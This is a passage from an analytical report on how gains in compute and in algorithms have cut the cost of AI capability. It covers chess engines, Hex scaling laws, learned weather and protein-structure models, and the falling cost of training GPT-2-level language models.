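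Hippke attributes 50–70% of the gain in rating to software and the rest to hardware. The two gains multiply to about 250-fold, so the cost of a given level of chess halved roughly every year. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the split could differ in longer ones.

### Why compute seems to explain almost everything

Compute can account for 88% of the variation in strength even if better software was worth a hundredfold or more, because hardware and software improved over the same years. A regression that includes only compute attributes to compute the effects of anything else that rose steadily alongside it.

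Suppose a tenfold increase in compute really adds only 121 rating points, half of what Thompson and colleagues found. Compute in their data grew by 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years, so it would add 17 points a year. If better software added another 17, ratings would rise by 34 points a year. The regression would still find about 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, and it could fit the data almost perfectly.

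Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this by crediting computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They also ran a check that removes the shared trend, comparing the change in rating from one observation to the next with the change in compute. The estimate for chess fell from 242 points to 93, with a wide margin of error, and compute accounted for only 3% of the variation. Such changes are noisy, and programmers may need years to make good use of a faster machine, so this is weak evidence against compute. But it suggests that the shared trend explains much of the 88%.

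Running one program at different speeds is a better way to isolate the effect of compute. In the 1970s a program called Chess 4.5 gained more than 200 points on a machine ten times as fast as its usual one. Hippke's tests of Stockfish 8 cover a much wider range, and the gain per tenfold increase varies enormously:

| Positions per move | Rating | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 747 |
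| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 335 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 81 |

Extra compute makes a program stronger, but the benefit shrinks as the program gets faster. The historical trend stayed roughly straight for six decades at least partly because programmers kept writing better programs. Using the 242-point figure to predict what Stockfish 8 would gain from a faster computer would give badly wrong answers at both ends of the table.

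### From Deep Blue to a phone

After Kasparov lost, there was less reason to build chess supercomputers. Thompson and colleagues find that the cost of the hardware behind chess programs peaked with Deep Blue and then fell. Hsu suggested in the talk *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that a few faster chess chips plugged into a PC might be enough to beat Kasparov. In 1999 he thought a desktop machine with such a chip might beat the world champion as early as 2000.

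Programs drew matches with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and Kasparov in 2003, but a machine with no special chip did not win such a match until 2006. ChessBase's *Shredder 9.0 wins the Copa Mercosur* (2005) reported that a program sold on CD had won a tournament in Argentina that year on standard hardware.

Kramnik, then world champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz 10 in late 2006 without winning a game. Müller (2020) says in *Historical riddle* that the program ran on a dual-core Fujitsu Siemens computer, but ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* describes a Transtec server searching about 9.5 million positions a second. That is about a twentieth of Deep Blue's usual 200 million.

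In August 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, a chess program running on a phone, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a Buenos Aires tournament that included grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009). Its results corresponded to a rating of 2938, higher than Kasparov's peak. The phone was an HTC with a 528 MHz processor, according to *Mercosur Cup 2009* by HIARCS, which made the program's chess engine.

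Regan, who estimates ratings from the quality of the moves, puts Pocket Fritz at 2905, give or take 165 points, and the 1997 Deep Blue at 2850, give or take 190. His estimates suggest that the phone was about as good as Deep Blue, which the ten games alone don't prove because the opponents were well below Kasparov's strength.

Better software must account for much of this step, because the phone had far less computing power than Deep Blue. Deep Blue's 30 ordinary processors alone ran about seven times as many clock cycles per second as the phone, and its 480 chess chips did most of the computing. In a later test that Regan cites, a program on a smartphone easily beat a program ten years older that ran on hardware 50 times as fast.

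The phone also weakens one of Moravec's arguments. He estimated that Deep Blue had about 3% of a human brain's processing power, and thought Kasparov might plausibly apply his own brain to chess with about 3% efficiency. He took the close match between these figures as support for his estimate of the brain's processing power. If the phone ran about one instruction per clock cycle, it had roughly 500 MIPS, or 1/200,000 of the processing power he estimated for a brain.

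By 2009, chess at about world-champion level met the cost and consumer-hardware tests. The previous version of Pocket Fritz sold for €49.99.

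## Hex: predicting a harder game from an easier one

The chess record mixes the effects of faster machines and better programs, and chess is played on only one size of board. Measuring how compute grows with difficulty requires a task that comes in graded sizes and a method that stays the same for all of them. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) used the board game Hex, which can be played on boards of different sizes. Jones trained programs on small boards and used the results to predict how well programs would play on larger ones.

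### A game that comes in sizes

Hex players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. The Danish poet and mathematician Piet Hein introduced the game in 1942. According to ICGA's *Hex Information*, the classic board is 11×11, though people also play on 10×10, 14×14 and 19×19. A larger board makes the game harder but leaves the rules unchanged.

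Hex can't end in a draw, and mathematicians have proved that the first player can always win. The proof doesn't reveal the winning moves, so programs have to search for them. According to Gao's *Why Hex*, programs solved every opening on 6×6 boards in seconds, on 7×7 in minutes, on 8×8 in hours and on 9×9 in months. They had solved only two openings on 10×10, and Gao thought they were unlikely to solve 11×11 without a much better way of discarding useless moves. Researchers can therefore compare a program with perfect play on boards up to 9×9, which nobody can do in chess.

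### Learning by self-play

Jones used AlphaZero, a method from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learns a game from its rules alone. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then explores the most promising moves, using the network to judge each new position. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the network would by itself. The program plays many games against itself this way, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the result of each game. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a single design learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, although the three games are quite different.

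Search still matters after training. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small network that trained for 2.5 days on eight graphics chips (GPUs). It reached a rating of 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but 1,658 with no search.

### What Jones measured

Jones trained about 200 models of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using about 500 GPU-hours. He rated them on the Elo scale with a perfect player at zero, so a model's rating shows how far it falls short of perfect play.

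For each board, he plotted the best rating reached at each amount of training compute. All seven curves have the same shape. They start flat at the level of random play, rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flatten again at perfect play. He fitted all of them with one model. If *b* is the length of the board's side and *C* is the training compute in FLOP, the rising line is

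*R* = 510 log₁₀(*C*) − 430*b* + *c*₁

and the floor, which represents random play, is

*F* = *c*₂ − 270*b*

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. The predicted rating is *R*, except that it can't fall below *F* or rise above zero.

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 510 points. Making the board one step larger lowers the line by 430 points, and recovering them takes 430/510 = 0.84 orders of magnitude more compute, or a factor of 7. The main result is that perfect play needs seven times as much compute for each step in board size. With just enough compute for perfect play on one board, a model would score only about 8% against a perfect player on the next size up.

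Jones also reports that each step up in board size quadruples the compute a model needs to start beating random play. His fitted slopes imply that this requirement only about doubles, because the floor also drops by 270 points. By either figure, the compute needed for perfect play grows faster.

Models fitted only to the small boards predicted performance on the larger ones, and the predictions improved as Jones included more boards in the fit. Forecasting this way takes little compute. Each one-step increase in board size multiplies the compute needed by 7, so a 3×3 board needs less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a 9×9 board.

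The factor of 7 is small compared with the growth in the number of possible positions. Gao puts that number at 10³⁷ on a 9×9 board and 10⁴⁶ on a 10×10 board, a billion times as many. A network evidently learns patterns that each apply to many positions.

Jones suggested a simple explanation for why strength rises so steadily with compute. Suppose each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute draws two-thirds of all the numbers, so it wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps a Hex program similarly has a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, and the program with the best strategy wins. Jones noted that the resemblance may be a coincidence. The fit also isn't exact. A two-thirds win rate at twice the compute corresponds to 400 points per tenfold increase, but the measured slope implies a win rate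 of about 70%.

### Larger boards and cheaper hardware

Reaching perfect play on 9×9 took about 3 hours on one GPU. The other rows in this table are extrapolated by multiplying by 7 for each step, and nobody has measured them. The costs use the rent of $2 an hour given earlier, which is for a newer chip than Jones had.

| Board | Time on one GPU | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 (measured time) | 3 hours | $6 |
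| 10×10 | 21 hours | $42 |
| 11×11 | 6 days | $290 |
| 12×12 | 43 days | $2,100 |
| 13×13 | 300 days | $14,400 |

With *k* = 7 in the difficulty-step relation, someone with a fixed budget can afford one more board step every ln(7)/ln(*g*) years, where *g* is the factor by which cost falls each year. One step takes 4.9 years at the recent rate of hardware improvement, 1.49 times a year, and 7.4 years at the long-run rate of 1.3. Even at the faster rate, someone who could only just afford 9×9 would wait about 20 years for 13×13. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the wait would be under six years even at the slower hardware rate.

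Little evidence is available to check the extrapolation. *Hexbot Part 4* (2026) describes a hobbyist's program for 11×11 Hex that trained for 24 hours. It became too strong for its maker's benchmark to measure, but the maker concluded that a network of that size needed more training. This is consistent with an estimate of six days and with many other estimates.

Perfect play is also a much higher standard than most people need. By the same extrapolation, perfect play on 19×19 would take one GPU nearly 100,000 years. Yet the developer of KataHex, a strong Hex program, trained a single network on boards of every size up to 27×27. *Analysis of the length of optimal games of Hex game* uses that network to estimate how long a perfectly played game lasts. The answers are almost certain up to 9×9 but only approximate from 10×10 onwards. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes a similar point about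 chess engines, which can already beat any human but may keep improving for many more orders of magnitude of compute.

### Exchanging training for search

Jones also varied how much the finished programs searched during play. With ten times as much training, a program could reach the same playing strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, for example by examining 10 positions per move instead of 150. The search can be reduced in this way until the program examines only one position per move.

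This surprised Jones at first, because searching for one move takes almost no computing power compared with a training run. He reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

The best balance between training and inference depends on how often people will use the program, so one that will play billions of games should get far more training than one built for a single match. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* finds that when *β* orders of magnitude of training can replace *α* orders of magnitude of inference, total compute is lowest if a fraction *α*/(*α* + *β*) of it goes to training. For Jones's trade-off, *β* is 1 and *α* is log₁₀(15), or about 1.18, so training should get about 54% of the compute.

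However, the amount of search that extra training can replace depends on how strong the program is. Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* repeated and extended the Hex experiment. Among weak programs, ten times the training replaced about 40 times the search. Among strong ones, it took 40 times the training to replace about 13 times the search. At perfect play, more training could no longer replace search, because even larger networks needed a minimum amount of search to reach that level.

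Epoch AI also examined other techniques, mainly for language models. Most could cut either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude by increasing the other by somewhat more than one. But when answers are easy to check, as with programs that must pass automatic tests, a developer might cut training compute by three or four orders of magnitude by increasing inference compute by five or six. The model would generate a huge number of attempts, and the developer would keep one that works. Epoch AI had low confidence in this estimate, which extrapolates over twice the range of the data.

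Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a rule of thumb that 10 times the inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the training compute. Jones's result, about 7 times, falls within that range, but it is also one of the rule's two sources.

### Other games

Other researchers have found the same straight line in other games, though with different slopes from the one for Hex. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after every move. Ratings in both games rose by about 220 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until the programs came close to perfect play. The slopes match even though Pentago allows up to 288 moves a turn and Connect Four at most 7.

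If Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, playing strength grows as a power of compute. The exponent is the slope divided by 400, which gives 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago and roughly 1.3 for Hex. With an exponent of 0.55, a player with twice its opponent's compute would win about 59% of games. Neumann and Gros couldn't explain why Hex differed. They suggested that the cause might be the games themselves or the networks, since they had varied only the width of their networks, while Jones had also varied depth.

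Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, playing strength rose with network size only up to a point and then fell. The networks had not reached perfect play, since Oware programs trained with different settings achieved higher ratings. In both games players keep removing pieces, so many different games end in the same few positions. The largest Oware networks learned these endings very well but forgot some of what they had learned about openings. The gain was worth less than the loss, because even a simple search can handle most endings. Someone who had tested only small networks would not have predicted the decline.

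In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They compared programs by which one scored higher on the same level and converted the results into Elo ratings. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. They fitted these trends to training runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP, then checked the forecasts against larger runs. At ten times that limit, the forecasts were within about 45 points. At a hundred times, they were about 80 points too high in both games. Forecasts of the average game score, the usual measure, were considerably less accurate.

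Zheng and colleagues also found that, as compute increased in Craftax, the smaller of two networks overtook the larger one and then fell behind again. They think this happened because the programs were giving up skill at fighting to get better at finding the way into a dungeon, which earned more reward. They doubt that one law covers every game.

None of these later studies varied the size of the game, so they support the straight line but don't test the factor of 7. That number comes from one game with simple rules and one learning method, and a better method could change it. The factor also depends on measuring size by the length of the board's side. Going from 3×3 to 4×4 adds 7 cells, while going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17, so each extra cell multiplies the compute by about 1.32 in the first case and 1.12 in the second. Many tasks people want to forecast, such as proving an open conjecture,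 have no natural size.

Testing the factor in other games with adjustable boards would now be fairly easy. In *Frontier Coding Agents Can Now Implement an AlphaZero Self-Play Machine Learning Pipeline*, Baybar, jsherwood and Kaplan gave AI coding agents three hours to build AlphaZero for Connect Four on their own. Some of the resulting programs played about as well as an existing solver.

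## Weather and protein structure: when a new method changes the price

Jones varied the size of the problem in Hex while keeping the learning method fixed. Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction show what happens when a new method is applied to much the same problem. Researchers in both fields had spent decades on calculations that improved slowly as computers got faster. Neural networks trained on past results then made better predictions, each with a small fraction of the computing power.

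### What more compute bought before

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes, each with its own temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. A supercomputer solves the equations that link neighbouring boxes, moves the weather forward by a small time step, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast day. Smaller boxes give better forecasts, but halving their width multiplies the work by eight. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) cut the width of its boxes from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016, which by that rule takes about 13,000 times as much computation. Forecasters also run an ensemble of many forecasts from slightly different starting points to see how uncertain the outcome is, which can multiply the work by another 50 to 100.

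Thompson and colleagues compared the computing power of NOAA, the US agency that forecasts the weather, with its average error in predicting daily high and low temperatures. Three days ahead, the error fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with an error about a third of a degree smaller, so, as in chess, performance improved linearly as computing power grew exponentially. At that rate, removing one more degree of error would take a thousand times the computing power. The relation is weaker when they compare changes from one observation to the next: the three-day gain per tenfold increase falls to a fifth of a degree, and the gains for four to seven days ahead can't be distinguished from zero.

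Proteins are chains of units called residues. The chains fold into three-dimensional shapes that largely determine what the proteins do. A computer could in principle simulate the folding atom by atom, but *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) reports that this has worked only for small proteins of 10 to 80 residues. Programs such as Rosetta instead built many candidate structures for each protein, and could build more of them with more computing power.

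The usual measure of success, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of residues in the right place. A score of 70 means the overall shape is right, and 90 means the details are right too. A prediction that scores above 95 is as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 6.7 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but this can't be taken as the rate at which the older methods improved with compute. The team reviewed about 200 papers and found usable compute figures for only five systems. Two of those were AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, the learned systems that overtook the older programs, and the team had to estimate AlphaFold's compute from that of another program.

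Their appendix has a better test of an older method, in which the Rosetta group ran its own program with more and more computing power. On the hardest proteins, a tenfold increase raised the score by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 points out of 100. The paper's text gives 3% for the same result, so one figure is probably wrong.

### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins in other organisms and lining up their sequences. If two residues tend to change together as proteins evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of residues, and uses each to update the other through 48 layers. Updates to the pair table work on triangles of residues, because the distances between any three points must be consistent. Another part of the network then treats each residue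 as a separate rigid piece and moves and rotates the pieces into place. The result goes back through the whole network several times to refine it.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*) trained AlphaFold on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of laboratory results. They then used a trained network to predict about 350,000 more structures, and trained again on a mixture of these and the laboratory ones.

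In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest held every two years in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have recently worked out but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest targets, which resemble no known structure. The best median on such targets had been about 40 in 2016 and 58.9 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold entered. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, remarked during the contest that the team had either nearly solved the problem or cheated.

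The rise from 40 to 87 is 47 points. The table shows how many tenfold increases in compute that rise would have required at each slope, and how long it would take before a fixed budget could buy that much compute if only hardware improved, at its recent rate of 1.49 times a year.

| Slope | Points per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases needed | Years of hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five contest systems, including both AlphaFolds | 6.7 | 7 | 40 |
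| Rosetta, figure in the text | 3 | 16 | 90 |
| Rosetta, figure in the appendix table | 0.3 | 157 | 900 |

The last row can't be taken literally because a straight line won't hold over such a distance. But all five contest systems span only about five tenfold increases in computing power, so AlphaFold 2 did better than the trend even at its most generous slope.

In MIT News' *Neil Thompson on computing power and innovation*, Thompson says AlphaFold's improvements are "well-predicted" by the growth in the compute it used. His claim is partly circular, because the fit includes both versions of AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 needed a lot of computation, but the Rosetta test suggests the older method would have gained little from the same amount.

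The training was small by the standards of language models, taking about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Even the largest amount of computing in Thompson and colleagues' protein data, 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, would cost about $17,000 at the H100 rent and 40% utilisation assumed earlier. DeepMind trained five versions, and the experiments that led to them must have cost much more.

A trained model predicts the structure of a protein of 384 residues in about a minute on one older graphics chip, not counting the database search. Laboratories take months to years to determine a single structure. A protein of 2,500 residues takes the model 2.1 hours, so each doubling in length multiplies the time by nearly six.

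### Learned weather models

GraphCast, also from DeepMind, predicts the world's weather six hours ahead from the weather now and six hours ago. It then treats that prediction as the current weather and repeats the process, reaching ten days in 40 steps. It represents the weather as 227 numbers at each of about a million grid points, spaced 28 km apart at the equator. The network contains no equations of physics. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, trained it to reproduce 39 years of past weather.

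ECMWF built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which works in the same six-hour steps. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.1.

| | GraphCast | AIFS 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | About 4 weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips | About 3 days on Nvidia A100 chips |
| Time for a 10-day forecast | Under 1 minute on one chip | 2.5 minutes on one chip |
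| Accuracy against ECMWF's physics model | Better on 90% of 1,380 measures | 12 to 24 hours ahead in the medium range |

The physics model takes about an hour on a supercomputer. According to ECMWF (2025), an AIFS forecast uses about a thousandth as much energy.

A lead of 24 hours means that the learned model's six-day forecast is as good as the physics model's five-day one. Thompson and colleagues' figures suggest how much more computing power the old method would have needed to gain that day. With NOAA's computing power in 2017, a four-day temperature forecast missed by about 0.4 degrees more than a three-day one. Closing that gap with computing power alone would have taken roughly 15 times as much. This estimate is only approximate because it mixes two agencies and different measures.

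Forecasters had expected to make better predictions by using smaller grid boxes. A common goal was a 1 km grid, which Thompson and colleagues say would need 2,000 times as much computing power. They also warned that progress in fields like weather forecasting would slow as chips improved more slowly. GraphCast, which appeared the same year, used a coarser grid than the best physics model and still beat it.

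AIFS went into daily operation on 25 February 2025, alongside the physics model. ECMWF supports it around the clock and gives the forecasts away as open data. NOAA followed on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). NOAA (2025) reports that its main learned model needs about 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics version.

ECMWF moved to version 2 of both its single forecast and its AI ensemble on 12 May 2026 and stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and other outside models. The new ensemble also forecasts ocean waves. In *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026), a version of AIFS that includes waves predicts their height with about 10% less error than the physics-based wave model.

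### A cost paid once

A physics model pays nearly its whole computing bill again with every forecast. A learned model pays most of it before the first one. If training costs *T*, each use of the trained model costs *c*, and each use of the old method costs *C*, the new method becomes cheaper after

*n* = *T* / (*C* − *c*) uses.

We can estimate *n* for AIFS. The training setup implies 64 chips, so three days of training would take about 4,600 chip-hours, or about $9,000 at $2 each. A forecast costs about 8 cents, so training costs as much as 110,000 AIFS forecasts, enough for 76 years at four a day. But if a physics forecast costs a thousand times as much as an AIFS one, as the energy figures suggest, training costs only as much as about 110 physics forecasts, and AIFS would pay for itself in four weeks.

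That comparison overstates the learned model's advantage, because the physics model uses a grid 2.5 times as fine. By the eightfold rule, the finer grid accounts for a factor of about 16 in the difference. On equal grids, the saving per forecast would be about 60-fold, and the savings would take a little over a year to equal what training used. NOAA's 0.3% figure has the same problem, since its physics model uses a 13 km grid. TechSpot also quotes NOAA's Kleist cautioning that the agency's energy savings leave out training.

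The cost of training doesn't include the cost of creating the data, which was much higher. Jumper and colleagues report that around 100,000 proteins have known structures. Even at three months each, that is 25,000 years of laboratory work. AlphaFold 2 also searches a database of 2.2 billion protein sequences. GraphCast and AIFS learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with runs of its physics model. In that sense, the learned models reuse decades of the computation they replace. Because the data is free to download, a small team can afford to rebuild either kind of system, though it could not have afforded to create the data.

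### Where the older methods still matter

Most learned weather models train to minimise the squared error, which counts one large miss more heavily than several small ones. When a storm could take either of two paths, a blurred forecast between them minimises the expected error. Lam and colleagues tested whether this explained GraphCast's lead by blurring the physics model's forecasts too, and GraphCast still did better on 88% of the measures. But blurring weakens extremes. AIFS predicts too little heavy rain, and the physics model is still better above 10 mm a day. AIFS also predicts too many half-cloudy skies and too few clear or overcast ones.

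Early versions of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall. Moldovan and colleagues fixed this by adding a final step to the network that turns negative values into zero, and by training the network with that step in place. The change adds almost no computation and accounts for most of an improvement of about one day in rainfall forecasts.

Learned models can handle some events unlike anything in their training data. AIFS predicted the record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than the physics model did. NOAA's AI model predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better than a physics model does, but their strength somewhat worse. According to ECMWF's newsletter, its AI ensemble is up to 25% better than its physics ensemble on some measures but worse high in the atmosphere. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that NOAA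 also runs an ensemble combining AI and physics forecasts, which consistently beat either kind alone in its first tests.

AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five of about 100 contest targets, three of which were parts of larger complexes. Its accuracy drops sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. Newer systems have been designed mainly to predict how proteins fit together, and Biohub reports that its open model ESMFold2 leads at predicting how proteins, including antibodies, bind to each other. Bouatta and colleagues write that predicting a protein's final shape doesn't explain how the protein folds into it.

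Unlike AlphaFold 2, the AI weather models still need the older system every day. A forecast has to start from a complete picture of the current weather, and satellites and weather stations supply only scattered measurements. ECMWF fills the gaps with its physics model, and AIFS starts from the result. When ECMWF prepared a new version of the physics model for 2026, the existing AI ensemble did worse with the new starting conditions. ECMWF had to train a new ensemble partly on output from the new physics model and switch both on the same day. So the AI models have to be retrained from time to time, and the thousandfold energy saving doesn't include the energy used to prepare the starting conditions.

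Lam and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their method should not be seen as a replacement for traditional forecasting. ECMWF is now trying to remove the dependence on traditional forecasting. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) presents an experimental approach that forecasts directly from measurements, without the physics model in between.

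## Language models: the falling cost of building and running a given level of skill

Like AI weather models, language models cost a lot to train and little for each use. Training costs far more for language models, though, and because they do many different jobs, no single measure of error covers them all. Researchers usually pick the score of a well-known older model and track what it costs to build a model that matches it, or to get answers from one. Both costs have fallen quickly, but estimates of the yearly fall range from less than twofold to about 900-fold.

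### Rebuilding GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a passage in fluent English, though it often strayed from the subject. Training took a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices and cost about $43,000, at $8 an hour per device.

*Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* describes nanochat, Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models from scratch. In January 2026, a nanochat model beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 benchmarks after 3.04 hours of training on one rented machine with eight H100 chips. At $24 an hour, the run cost $73, about 1/600 of the cost of training the original GPT-2. That means the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year.

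Karpathy thought further savings were quite possible, and the cost nearly halved within six weeks. The first five records below come from nanochat's *Leaderboard*, and the last comes from programmerraja's *Nanochat*. All the costs assume a rate of $24 an hour.

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | First record |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | Less precise arithmetic |
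| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | More text between adjustments |
| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | A different dataset |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an AI agent |
| 14 March | 1.65 | $40 | More changes found by an AI agent |

At $40, the cost has fallen about 1,100-fold since 2019, or 2.7-fold a year. At the pace of the six weeks in the table, it would fall about 160-fold in a year, but six weeks is too short a period to give a reliable yearly rate.

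The biggest single gain came from switching the dataset to ClimbMix, a collection from Nvidia. Another contributor suggested it after Karpathy had tried several others and found them all worse. The AI agent tested its ideas on a much smaller model that trains in about five minutes, and the successful ones also worked on the full-sized model.

"GPT-2 level" is slightly imprecise. When Karpathy repeated the run seven times with the new dataset, the average score was just above GPT-2's, but three runs fell short. The price is also uncertain. A two-hour run costs about $15 on spot machines, according to nanochat, but these are cheap because their owner can take them back at any time. That price isn't fairly comparable with the $43,000 of 2019, which assumes no such discount.

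The fall from $43,000 to $73 can be split into three parts. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, three times as much as running the model. GPT-2 was probably trained on about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats, which took roughly 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

| | 2019 | January 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed | 9 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 21× |
| Peak FLOP per dollar | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3× |
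| Share of the peak used | 11% | 50% | 4.5× |

OpenAI never published the number of tokens, so the estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction. If the true number was lower, better methods saved less and keeping the chips busy saved more, but the two gains would still multiply to about 94.

Karpathy had already matched GPT-2 on one benchmark in 2024, for $672. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach estimates that this run used about a third of the original's FLOP. So most of the saving up to 2024 came from cheaper chips and using them more fully, and most of the reduction in FLOP has come since.

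A GPT-2-level model easily passes the rebuilding test for a routine task, but few people have a use for one. How fast the methods improved is more useful to know, because larger models use many of the same methods.

### A 45-minute job in 81 seconds

A related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, uses an even smaller model of 124 million parameters. Contestants train it on eight H100s until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls to 3.28. The first record, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. Two years later, djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, reported a time of 81.2 seconds. At $24 an hour for the eight H100s, the cost of a run fell from $18 to 54 cents.

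That is a 33-fold gain in two years, or 5.8 times a year. But the starting point was close to GPT-2's 2019 design, so contestants could begin by adding ideas published since then. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records set by March 2026, when the gain stood at 31-fold. Ideas taken from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest a factor of 1.6.

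It therefore makes more sense to spread the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, as Gundlach does, which gives 1.6 times a year. He finds that nearly all of the gain came from using fewer FLOP. Other improvements, such as using the chips more fully, contributed a factor of only about 1.1, because the 2024 baseline software was already well optimised.

In a test on a model of GPT-2's full size, the contest's tricks brought gains nearly as large as on the small model. One of them, a method of adjusting parameters called Muon, was later used to help train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, thinks some of the tricks won't help with larger models.

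Improvements have become harder to find. The 81.2-second record beat the previous one by 0.6 seconds, and the three Yale students who set it ran dozens of failed experiments first. Leaderboard times exclude failed experiments. AI systems may make the search cheaper. METR counted four records that credit an AI agent alongside a person, all fairly shallow improvements, and Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) announced in June that an automated system had set a new record for small-model training speed. Such a search can cost much more than the run it improves, and METR notes that the teams behind the four earlier records hadn't disclosed how much compute their agents used.

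### How fast training methods improve

The threefold yearly gain used in the background section comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to published results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that algorithmic efficiency in language models grew 2.8-fold a year. Later work has produced both lower and much higher figures.

Gundlach and his team ran experiments testing individual innovations on small models. For models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, they estimate a 155-fold gain over the same eleven years, or 1.58 times a year. Over ten years, a rate of 1.6 times a year gives about a 110-fold gain, while a rate of 2.8 gives about 30,000-fold.

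Scale explains much of the gap. Most of the innovations studied save about the same fraction of compute at any size, but the few that save more as models grow account for the largest gains. The main one is the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Another is DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Developers had tended to build models that were too large for the amount of training text, which wasted more compute as budgets grew.

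Most of the measured progress in algorithms appears only at large scale. A laboratory with a large budget gains more from the same published ideas than a student with one graphics card. Rising budgets therefore caused some of the progress that researchers had credited to algorithms. Without the growth in compute, the Transformer's advantage would have stayed much smaller.

Data is harder to account for. The speedrun fixes the dataset, so its rate of 1.6 excludes any gain from better text. With a rough allowance for data, Gundlach gets a factor of about 2.2 a year. He thinks much of this reflects better use of data, such as training once on more text instead of many times on the same text. Some datasets may also resemble the tests more closely, and that saving wouldn't carry over to other work.

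The highest estimates cover recent years and larger models. They include Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year and MIRI's catch-up figure of 60-fold. For a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP to train in late 2022, repeating the same run on H100s, at $2 an hour and 40% of peak speed, would cost $14 million. The table shows what it would cost to match that model four years later if each rate had held throughout.

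| Estimate | Gain per year | Cost in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, fixed data | 1.6× | $2.1 million |
| Speedrun, with better data | 2.2× | $600,000 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | $230,000 |
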